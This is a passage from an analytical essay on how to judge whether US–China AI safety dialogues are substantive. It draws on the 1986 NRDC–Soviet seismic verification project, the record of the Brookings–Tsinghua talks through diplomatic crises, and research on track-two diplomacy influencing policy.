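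The contributors gave up little by agreeing to all this. The agenda emphasises "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by cooperating, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its topics range from child abuse images to loss of control, so most safety researchers could find their own work in it. An agenda that ranked the topics would have been harder to agree on. The passage on open-weight models was perhaps the most awkward for some contributors. It warns that developers are about to release models that lack effective safeguards and may help with biological attacks. One contributor worked for Alibaba, which gives away many of its models.

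Outsiders can judge the agenda's effect by looking for grants and experiments that cite it. Casper and Mindermann concede that investment in safety research still lags behind investment in more capable systems. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and no research agenda can fix a failure to use those methods.

The Consensus is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts wrote its second edition under Yoshua Bengio, and 29 national governments back the project. Singer and Munga (2026), introducing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Co-authors of a review have to agree on what the evidence shows, which is harder than agreeing that more evidence would be useful. But they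 mostly summarise published research, which doesn't require giving foreign researchers access to laboratories. With so many authors, it is also hard to tell what American and Chinese experts worked out together.

A paper about US–China cooperation need not be a product of it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 texts from governments, companies and legal scholars, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They read these in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one dealt with. Two of the authors then independently judged how far the two countries' views overlapped, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The main results were:

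| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems nobody can explain | Testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability |

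The American side of the comparison is out of date. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of them, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is no longer in force. The method also depends on the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure how consistently different people coded the same text. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, but all the researchers were based in Britain or the United States, so the study is not joint US–China work.

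The results from Siddiqui and colleagues are still useful for judging joint papers. If American and Chinese scientists jointly call for reliable AI, they repeat what documents in both countries already said. If they agree on what companies must disclose, a topic on which the study found little overlap, at least one side has probably learned something or changed its mind.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

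In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences turned a proposal into a working joint experiment on monitoring nuclear tests in seven weeks. American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter had sought a ban on all nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was verification. Seismometers can record waves from underground explosions, but small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at long range, and the Soviet Union had long resisted the inspections that the United States wanted.

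Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in August 1985. Two months later his close adviser, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*). Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) was separately working on a similar idea. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, Cochran proposed stations staffed jointly by Americans and Soviets around both countries' main test sites, in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov had the Soviet government's approval by 28 May.

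Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in just over a week. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu, were in place by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

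The first instruments were surface seismometers with portable recorders, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. The Soviet side then prepared boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less noise. Scripps ordered better equipment worth more than $600,000, including high-frequency seismometers. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) reported that the stations met the specifications of a planned global network, so other seismologists knew what quality of data to expect.

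The Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* cited a report that Moscow had promised to admit the Americans even if Washington kept Soviet scientists out. The offer was generous, but the stations had no Soviet tests to record in 1986. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted on switching the stations off for each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and the scientists had such trouble getting back to restart them that the stations were down about half the time that spring. One benefit of the rule was that Moscow, which had never announced its tests before, now had to warn an American environmental group about each one.

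The US government had no part in the project and was sceptical of it, as the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets* reported. NRDC officials admitted that they wanted to push the Reagan administration towards a test ban, which it opposed. The administration quickly let the equipment leave the country but restricted visas. Soviet seismologists could stay for only seven days and could not visit the Nevada sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of Washington's preferred method for measuring explosions. Moscow refused these terms, so the two teams met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988.

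### What the stations showed

In September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to find out how well the stations worked, as Cochran (1989) recounts in a chapter of *New Technologies and the Arms Race*. Three US congressmen watched one of the explosions, which was 10 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). An existing treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, 15,000 times that size. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion, although waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at about the same time. Seismologists anywhere could check the recording by comparing the earthquake's arrival with their own records.

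American seismologists had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviets muffled the explosions in large caverns. The calculation assumed that the Soviet Union had seismically quiet sites and rock that carried high-frequency waves well. The early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions. However, Charles Archambeau, who helped make the calculation, also led the project's seismic research. Three stations around one test site could not show that a network would detect a secret test anywhere in a country that large, and seismologists continued to disagree about how far the results applied elsewhere.

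The stations also helped assess an old accusation by some American officials that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less strength under the Kazakh test site than under Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger from far away than an equal one in Nevada. By recording American tests, whose size the US government knew, the Kazakh stations could measure the difference. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

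The US Air Force took over the monitoring programme and paid for it from 1988, according to Cochran's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits the project with prompting the two governments to run their own experiments. The Senate then approved the 150-kiloton treaty by 98 votes to 0 in 1990. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has not entered into force. Von Hippel and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and visits attract much more attention from governments than papers do. They are judging their own work, but the Air Force's funding suggests that it considered the data useful.

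Joint tests can also prove less than they seem to, because the host chooses the conditions. In July 1989 the NRDC and Velikhov's scientists measured radiation from a nuclear-armed missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, and a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from up to 70 metres away. The year before, the US State Department had rejected a similar Soviet proposal, arguing that such detectors would fail if the warheads were shielded. The US had its own reasons to keep its cruise missiles out of arms control, but the objection was fair, because a navy that wanted to hide a warhead would shield it.

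### How far AI work has got

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the talks' published results as project reports by each side and three reports on terminology. In the same collection, Xiao Qian still proposes "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing". The public record of the talks shows no joint test, although the participants may have done unpublished work.

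In a convincing joint test of AI, American and Chinese institutes would run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on the same models and publish their methods and scores, including any disagreements. Testing an open-weight Chinese model doesn't require its developer to reveal anything, since anyone can download it, but outsiders can repeat the test. Testing an unreleased model would show much more trust, but outsiders couldn't check the results unless a third institute also got access.

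Governments have reasons to be careful about technical exchanges. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that some safety techniques also make models more useful, so sharing them could strengthen a rival. Exchanges can also reveal weaknesses, for instance that the AI systems running a country's infrastructure are easy to disrupt. Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to share the details of tests for capabilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight. It is therefore reasonable to expect a serious technical dialogue to include an exchange on such tests, even between rivals.

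Sharing incident data is harder because each side has to admit failures. The channel Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 will reach this level only when one government uses it to report an incident the other did not already know about. Outsiders probably won't see the reports, but the two governments could publish yearly counts by type without naming companies. If an incident later becomes public, journalists can ask when the other government first heard of it.

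Changes in laboratory procedure are the most valuable follow-up and among the easiest to misread. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classified this testing under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. American tests for such dangers usually measure whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI. Two laboratories could therefore both report testing for chemical risks while measuring different things. Changes can also be temporary. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted this reference.

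### Would it have happened anyway?

CAICT later renamed that category "bottom lines/red lines". IDAIS scientists had published their own list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, but CAICT might have chosen the name without their influence, because Chinese officials have long used both phrases for all sorts of rules.

The same problem affects most technical follow-up. Researchers who want to work together will often find each other at conferences or online, and the organizers of several dialogues can claim the same result. All four conveners of the first IDAIS meeting also sit on the Singapore Consensus steering committee, as does Chris Meserole, a founding member of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. If two of their colleagues write a paper together, readers can't safely credit it to any single meeting.

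The Kazakh stations are easier to attribute to a meeting. Cochran and Velikhov had each thought of the idea, and Archambeau had already designed a monitoring system for an international group of parliamentarians. But American seismologists needed Soviet permission to install anything there, and they got it within a week of the Moscow workshop. The political effects are harder to trace. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviets reciprocated. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness. But the Soviet moratorium had lasted a year by then and may have swayed more votes than the seismometers did.

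For papers and other countable work, a before-and-after comparison can help. An evaluator would match American-Chinese pairs of researchers who met at a dialogue with pairs who did not meet but who work in the same fields and have similar seniority and records of joint work. If joint work grows faster among the pairs who met, the difference in growth is an estimate of what the dialogue added.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 pairs wrote 4 joint papers in the three years before a dialogue and 14 in the three years after. Another 40 pairs who did not meet went from 4 papers to 10. The dialogue's estimated effect is:

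(14 − 4) − (10 − 4) = 4 papers

The other 6 extra papers would probably have appeared anyway. Even the remaining 4 could be due to chance. If papers appear independently of each other, the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is roughly the square root of the total number of papers, √(4 + 14 + 4 + 10), or 5.7, which is larger than the estimate of 4. An evaluator would need many more pairs to be confident. With 400 pairs in each group and the same rates, the estimate would be 40 papers with a standard error of about 18, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

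In real data, the pairs wouldn't be independent. Ten people from each country make 100 pairs, and one energetic professor belongs to ten of them. Organisers also tend to invite people who already want to cooperate, so the evaluator should check that both groups' joint work was growing at the same rate before the meeting. Invited people who failed to get a visa could serve as the comparison group, since they differ less from those who attended. Participants may also introduce their colleagues to each other afterwards, which would increase joint work in the comparison group and make the dialogue look less useful than it was.

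### Safety in parallel

A bigger objection is that joint work may be the wrong thing to count. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that each country getting better at building AI safely matters far more than the two agreeing to do the same things. Nobody yet knows how to keep much more powerful systems safe, and binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan therefore proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does.

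Dialogue still has two uses in this approach. Each side can pass on warnings and testing methods, as long as they improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Each side can also find out how well the other understands a danger. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether the Chinese side has done real work on it.

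If Sheehan is right, many substantive dialogues will never produce a joint test, so both finding one and not finding one are weaker evidence. The earlier invented example assumed joint tests in 40 per cent of substantive dialogues and 5 per cent of performative ones. If the figure for substantive dialogues is instead 15 per cent, an observer who starts with a 25 per cent probability that a dialogue is substantive would raise it to 50 per cent after a joint test, rather than 73, and lower it to 23 per cent without one, rather than 17.

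The argument also gives organisers of empty talks an excuse, because they can always say the benefits are domestic and hard to see. Outsiders can ask them which test, warning or rule changed after a meeting, and check its date and details. Laboratories in both countries may start testing whether models can evade human control simply because they have read the same papers. The meeting is a much more likely source if both adopt the same unusual threshold a few months after their scientists met, before anyone has published it.

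## Whether talks continue when official relations worsen

Glossaries and joint tests depend on people continuing to meet, which becomes harder when their governments quarrel. An American expert who travels to meet Chinese officers during a dispute over Taiwan may have to explain the trip to an employer or to Congress. A Chinese expert often needs permission to travel, and the official who grants it may later have to defend the decision. Continued attendance is therefore some evidence that the participants, and the officials who let them go, value the talks.

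### Why a crisis is a natural test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the burden of attending a meeting is normally 1 unit of time and trouble, and that a crisis adds 4 units of political risk. Attending in quiet times shows only that the meeting is worth more than 1 unit to a participant, while attending during the crisis shows that it is worth more than 5. Someone who came mainly for the travel would probably stay away during the crisis.

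Continued talks would be hard to fake when official relations worsen, because organisers don't control when a politician visits Taiwan or a Chinese balloon flies over Montana. They do control the wording of a joint statement, and they can arrange a token joint test.

Continuing to meet during a crisis is weak evidence of serious talks if the crisis adds little risk for the participants. A retired professor, for example, runs hardly any extra risk by joining a private video call. A crisis can also make a meeting more valuable, because official channels have closed and each government wants to know what the other is thinking. Participants may then attend for news about the crisis rather than to work on AI.

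An observer should record four things:

- **Meetings held against meetings planned.** Few dialogues publish a schedule, so their earlier pace has to serve as the plan. A video call counts for less than a meeting abroad because it is cheaper and easier to hide.
- **Seniority of those attending.** A dialogue can keep to its calendar while assistants replace the people who matter. Serving officials and staff of military institutes are the most informative, because somebody has to authorise them.
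- **Topics dropped.** If a group that used to discuss nuclear crises now discusses education, the original dialogue has more or less ended.
- **Time until resumption.** The clock should run until the next meeting of the same kind at the same level. A promise to resume does not stop it.

### The American and Soviet academies in 1980

In January 1980, weeks after invading Afghanistan, the Soviet Union exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had run exchanges with its Soviet counterpart since 1959. In February the American academy suspended joint symposia, at first for six months. It still let individual scientists travel under the exchange programme, though many Americans refused to go.

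In the same year the American academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. From 1981 its members regularly met privately with a group from the Soviet academy to discuss nuclear arms. They kept meeting after Soviet negotiators walked out of the official talks in Geneva in late 1983. The committee later began the talks with Chinese scientists that produced the nuclear glossary.

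In 1980 the American academy suspended its symposia with the Soviet academy, the most visible part of their exchanges, and soon afterwards opened a less visible channel on a more dangerous subject, arms control. An observer who recorded only whether "the exchanges" continued would have misread what happened. The symposia were a good thing to suspend because the Soviet side wanted the prestige and access to Western science they gave it. Suspending arms-control talks would have been a poor choice, since the Americans wanted them just as much and few people would have noticed their absence.

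The crisis may not have caused the new channel, since many scientists were alarmed about the arms race anyway, and Soviet and American physicists already knew each other from Pugwash.

### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, including the annual talks on defence policy. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Kimmel sees this as part of a longer pattern that includes the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet in 2001.

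Relations had partly recovered by November 2022, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali and agreed to resume climate talks. Their defence ministers met in Cambodia that month, but the regular military talks did not resume.

### The unanswered call of February 2023

The US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, the same day, but the Chinese military declined. The two countries had a communication link for such situations, and there is no sign of a technical fault. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

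Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already put off a trip to Beijing. American diplomats had prepared for the visit in December and had to prepare again in mid-2023, according to *US-China Effort To Set “Guardrails” Back On Track For Now* (Gupta, 2023). By then relations were improving. According to The Diplomat (2024), the improvement began with a meeting in Vienna in May 2023 between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top foreign-policy official, Wang Yi.

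The table gives the time until resumption for five official contacts.

| Contact | Interrupted | Next held or agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | November 2022 (presidents agree to resume) | 3 months |
| Blinken's visit to Beijing | February 2023 | June 2023 | 4 months |
| Call between defence ministers | February 2023 | April 2024 | 14 months |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
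| Drug control | August 2022 | January 2024 (working group meets) | 18 months |

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, contrasted the defence policy talks of 8 and 9 January 2024 with the "stalemate" of early 2023. Later that month, a Chinese military spokesman confirmed that military dialogues had "steadily resumed", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

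On 15 and 16 February 2023, in the middle of the balloon crisis, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed what China Daily called a "modest call to action" on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The endorsement did not require the two governments to do anything for each other, or even to meet one-on-one, so the fact that it went ahead is almost no evidence that either took the subject seriously.

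### The record of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security are unofficial, so China's announcement of August 2022 did not cover them. Their record is easiest to reconstruct from notices by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS (2022) gives dates for the first six rounds, and later notices give dates for all the others except the seventh. CISS counted seven rounds as of 10 August 2023, when the two teams' working group on terminology first met, so the seventh must have taken place in the sixteen months between the sixth round and that meeting.

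| Date | Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Official relations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Round 1, Beijing | |
| February 2020 | Round 2, Munich | |
| October 2020 | Round 3, online | |
| April 2021 | Round 4, online | |
| October 2021 | Round 5, online | |
| April 2022 | Round 6, online | |
| August 2022 | Round 7, at an unknown date between April 2022 and August 2023 | China suspends military, crime and climate talks |
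| February 2023 | | Balloon crisis |
| May 2023 | | Sullivan and Wang meet in Vienna |
| September 2023 | Round 8, Milan | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi meet in California |
| January 2024 | | Defence policy talks resume |
| February 2024 | Round 9, Munich | |
| June 2024 | Round 10, Bali | |
| October 2024 | Round 11, Venice | |
| February 2025 | Round 12, Munich | |
| April 2025 | | Trump announces sweeping tariffs |
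| October 2025 | | Trump and Xi meet in Busan |
| November 2025 | Round 13, Dubai | |
| February 2026 | Round 14, Munich | |

The first six rounds were about six months apart on average. At that pace, the teams would have met three times between April 2022 and the end of September 2023. They met twice, so the dialogue slowed in the worst period but didn't stop.

The crises may not explain even that. China's pandemic rules made foreign travel difficult until January 2023. John Allen, the retired general who chaired the American side, resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022, two months before Pelosi's trip. The teams were also moving from video calls back to meetings abroad, which take longer to arrange.

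The participants were still senior. Allen and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had opened the sixth round, which had more than 30 participants. CISS (2023) again counted more than 30 in Milan, where Colin Kahl gave a speech. Kahl had run Pentagon policy until that July, so the Chinese experts could talk to someone who had held that post when Austin's call went unanswered. Zhu Qichao, of China's National University of Defense Technology, helped close the meeting. His university belongs to the Chinese military, which had not yet resumed its regular talks with the Pentagon. Someone in the military presumably approved his trip, which is better evidence that Beijing valued the dialogue than the number of rounds is.

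Taking part may have been uncomfortable for some. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists the Chinese team and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Zhu is not on the list, so Zhu had either left the team or become one of the unnamed members. The latter would suggest that attending carried some risk.

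The teams also kept discussing the core topics. Before the crises, they compared definitions of autonomous weapons and worked through hypothetical incidents. They did both again in Milan, using cases that included drone swarms and large language models. According to the notice for the sixth round, the teams also discussed confidence-building measures, which are steps such as advance warnings that make accidental conflict less likely. The notice for Milan mentions reducing risks, but not such measures. That topic may have become too difficult, since Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng of CISS later wrote that falling trust had made confidence-building measures less certain.

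Later rounds shifted towards loss of control over AI and misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, according to CISS's notice of the thirteenth round (2025). Rivals find these subjects easier to discuss than each other's weapons, but the large increase in AI capabilities since 2019 was also reason enough to change the agenda. The teams still discussed AI and nuclear weapons. The fourteenth round had more than 40 participants, according to CISS (2026).

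The trade war of 2025 was another test. The teams had been meeting about every four months, but after February 2025 they did not hold another full round for nine months. They met in Dubai two weeks after Donald Trump and Xi reached a temporary truce in Busan. CISS and the Carnegie Endowment did hold a separate online dialogue, partly about AI, on 3 April 2025 (CISS, 2025), the day after Trump announced the tariffs, though the organisers must have set the date earlier.

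Both long gaps since 2022 therefore coincided with bad relations, and both ended after relations began to improve. The dialogue still met far more often than the official one on AI. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after May 2024. Brookings and Tsinghua held five rounds in that time.

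### What the participants say

Edelman and Hass, who both take part on the American side, discussed the talks on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. Edelman said the talks rest on "mutual interest", not mutual trust, and compared them to American and Soviet conversations during the Cold War. By this account, they continued because experts in both countries fear that AI could start a war neither country wants. Edelman conceded that the state of the wider relationship has always been one of the main obstacles, but neither described what happened after Pelosi's visit or the balloon.

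In the fullest Chinese account, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), Xiao and Zhu write that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as trust declined, but that the teams still held two dialogues a year "[e]ven during the lowest point" of relations. Going by the numbering, there were three rounds in 2022 and 2023 together, so one of those years had only one, unless Xiao and Zhu also count the working group's video call. This small exaggeration shows why observers should keep their own list of dates.

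Xiao and Zhu add that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, details missing from the American account. The Chinese authorities therefore knew about the meetings and let them continue while closing official channels.

In a public discussion transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao admitted the talks became harder as American sanctions accumulated. Xiao thought the talks had met their original aims, but that political tension had limited progress. Xiao also said the five nuclear powers' official glossary had encouraged the two teams to attempt one for AI.

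Other participants described practices that may have helped. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said that the first in-person meetings created friendships that lasted through the pandemic. Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Each could then tell sceptics at home that the other side understood the dangers, which weakened the argument for cutting corners to keep up. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the exercises, made sure nobody could tell whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States. Participants could then discuss an accident with AI weapons without accusing anyone, which is especially useful when a real incident is in the news.

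The American and Chinese accounts agree on the main points, including the difficulties. But all the accounts come from participants, who have reason to present the dialogue as durable.

### When survival means little

Many unofficial dialogues continue when official relations worsen. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its 15th annual security dialogue in Guizhou in October 2025, less than two weeks after Trump had threatened China with an extra 100 per cent tariff. A separate dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth meeting in Beijing later that month, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A dialogue on nuclear security that began in 2018 also outlasted both crises, though its members did not meet in person between the start of the pandemic and January 2024, according to NTI, the American organiser.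 These examples probably overstate the survival rate, because organisers publicise meetings but seldom announce that a dialogue has ended.

Some dialogues survive because they threaten nobody. The EU–China human rights talks reached their 40th round with almost no progress, which may have helped them last, since neither side had much reason to leave. Private funding can also keep a dialogue going. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, as funders of the Tsinghua talks. This prevents a government from ending the talks by withdrawing its money, as the Pentagon agency that paid for the US–China nuclear dialogue could. But it also means that neither government has to decide each year that the talks are worth funding.

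Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of substantive unofficial dialogues survive a crisis and 60 per cent of performative ones do. Survival is then 1.33 times as likely for a substantive dialogue, so it raises a 25 per cent probability that a dialogue is substantive to only 31 per cent. Suppose instead that the dialogue kept its hardest topics and people from military institutes still came, and that this happens in 40 per cent of substantive dialogues and 10 per cent of performative ones. This is four times as likely for a substantive dialogue, so it raises the probability from 25 per cent to 57 per cent.

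### When suspension is a mark of worth

A government that wants to punish another will look for something to withdraw that the other would miss. The Diplomat (2024) observed that Washington had generally been more invested than Beijing in military and anti-drug talks, and that China had often used them as leverage. Beijing's August 2022 list fits this pattern. It included the military channels that American officials considered essential for avoiding accidents, but left out trade and finance, where China had more to lose.

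Suspending cooperation also gave Beijing something to offer later. *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (Gupta, 2024) reports that the two sides presented renewed military communication and action on fentanyl ingredients among their main results at the November 2023 summit in California. Much of this restored or built on cooperation that existed before Pelosi's trip.

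But a channel can be valuable to one side without achieving anything. After the Belgrade bombing, China suspended its human rights dialogue with the United States along with arms-control talks. American leaders needed the human rights talks to answer critics at home, so Beijing could punish them by stopping the talks, even if they had never helped a prisoner. Suspension is therefore evidence that the suspending government thinks its rival wants the channel, but not that the channel changed what anyone knew or did.

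### Facts that separate the cases

When a government suspends talks, the most useful evidence is which channels it kept open. Closing every channel at once reveals little about any one of them, but a government that closes only some probably picks those whose loss would hurt the other side most and itself least. It also helps to know what the other side offered to get the channel back, and whether people at lower levels kept working in the meantime. A government that asks for a channel's return month after month presumably wants more than the appearance of dialogue. If nobody asks, the channel was probably not worth much to either side.

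When talks continue through a crisis, observers need evidence that attending became harder, such as refused visas, warnings from employers, hostile articles or participants asking to stay anonymous. It also helps to know whether the group discussed the crisis. If experts on military AI met weeks after the balloon affair and never asked how an AI system might misidentify a balloon, they were probably avoiding difficult questions.

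The missing date of the seventh Brookings–Tsinghua round matters for the same reason. If the teams met in May 2022, before Pelosi went to Taiwan, the meeting is no evidence of how they behave in a crisis. If they met in February 2023, while the Chinese military was refusing Austin's call, it would be the best evidence of commitment in the record. The Tsinghua report of 2024 dates a count of agreed terms to "February 2023", so they may have met that month. The date could equally be a misprint for 2024, since the working group on terminology first met in August 2023.

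## Whether governments and developers act on what was discussed

Unofficial talks can continue through disputes between two governments without influencing either of them. Participants may still learn a lot, but most organisers hope the discussions will eventually change what a ministry or laboratory does. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas, texts or people from unofficial talks into official policy. Clear proof of transfer would be strong evidence that a dialogue is substantive, but it is hard to get because governments seldom say where an idea came from and participants are tempted to see their own influence in decisions they like.

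### How an idea gets from the talks into policy

An idea passes from talks into policy or practice in three steps. Someone raises it in the talks, a participant takes it to someone with authority, and that person's government or company changes its wording or conduct.

| Step | Record it can leave | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An idea appears in the talks | Joint statement, organisers' report, participant's article | A participant may have brought the idea from their own government |
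| A participant carries it to someone with authority | Briefing note, official observer's report, participant's new government job | The official may have ignored it |
| Wording or conduct changes | Speech, readout, regulation, budget, company safety framework | The official may have got the idea elsewhere |

The second step is usually the hardest for outsiders to see, because it often happens in a private conversation. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005) cites a Jordanian participant who claimed to have briefed up to fifty officials on unofficial talks. A historian could confirm this claim only from the officials' diaries or memories.

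Kaye argues that an idea also needs a "mentor", a policymaker who adopts it and has the power to act on it. Mentors take up ideas that help them at home and abroad, so a good proposal may wait years for one. Bunn (2025) similarly notes that in US–China talks on nuclear weapons, officials need the political cover of a decision from the top before they can negotiate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that participants bring half of a dialogue's ideas to an official, that officials take 20 per cent of those seriously, and that policy changes in 20 per cent of those cases. Each idea then has a 2 per cent chance of changing policy (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a dialogue produces ten ideas and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one changes policy is about 18 per cent. If a mentor got officials to take 60 per cent of the ideas they receive seriously, that chance would rise to about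 46 per cent. A serious dialogue can therefore easily have no influence, and finding the right official may help it more than producing another paper.

Ideas may reach AI developers more easily than governments, because a safety researcher who attends a meeting can rewrite her own company's tests without persuading a minister. Outsiders may be able to see the change by comparing dated versions of the company's safety framework, but they still have to find out why the company made it.

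### What studies of unofficial talks have found

Researchers have studied whether dialogue carries over into policy mostly in peace processes, and their studies do not give a success rate. Kaye interviewed participants in Middle Eastern security dialogues and drew on published accounts of South Asian ones. Both sets of talks often changed how participants thought but rarely influenced policy directly. According to Kaye's longer study for RAND, published in 2007, about 100 unofficial events on the Middle East in the 1990s brought together some 750 people, around 200 of them from the military. By 2007 Kaye had still found no extensive change in security policy in either region.

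Unofficial talks had smaller successes, particularly in South Asia. India and Pakistan adopted several measures that unofficial groups had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. In the clearest case, participants became officials. I. K. Gujral had taken part in unofficial talks between India and Bangladesh, partly about sharing the water of the Ganges, and then became India's foreign minister and later prime minister. S. A. M. S. Kibria, from the Bangladeshi side, became finance minister. According to Kaye, the talks helped the two countries reach their treaty on the river. Outsiders can look for such cases by comparing lists of participants with later government appointments.

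Other examples rest on weaker evidence. A Jordanian participant told Kaye that a joint study with an Israeli colleague had influenced the security section of their countries' peace treaty. The claim may be true, but it came from someone who had worked on the study. Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, learned of the idea of a regional security regime from well-connected participants and discussed it at the United Nations in 1997. This influence is easier to trace, but it led only to a speech.

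Ideas from unofficial dialogues are much less likely to influence officials when no official negotiations are under way. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives held between 1992 and 2004. They interviewed 19 organisers and held two workshops with other practitioners. During the official peace process of the 1990s, 28 initiatives aimed mainly at producing proposals or other concrete results. After the process collapsed and violence broke out in 2000, only 9 did, while the number that aimed mainly at building relationships stayed at 14.

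Çuhadar and Dayton found that few organisers of the 79 initiatives had planned how to affect policy, though they do not say how many of the initiatives affected it. Most organisers tried to invite the "right" people, such as experts with political connections, but had only vague ideas of what those people would do afterwards. One Israeli organisation, which had run talks on the future of Jerusalem, was more systematic. It lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators then tried out some of its ideas on the negotiators.

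The United States and China have no mediator in their AI talks, so an unofficial group has to persuade each government separately. Fisher and colleagues report that unofficial talks often fail to influence official policy when their ideas reach the leaders of only one side. This could easily happen with AI, because Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs. Fisher and colleagues also describe a dilemma that the political scientist Herman Kraft identified. People close to officials have more influence and better information, but they find it harder to think critically about policy.

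The least encouraging of these studies, *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022), covers Yemen and Syria. It draws on the views of 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants, all of whom had attended, organised or funded peace efforts. People in both countries were trying to influence the official talks and mostly failing, mainly because those talks had stalled. Interviewees also complained that the warring parties and the UN showed little interest, that some consultations were box-ticking exercises, and that competing organisers did not coordinate.

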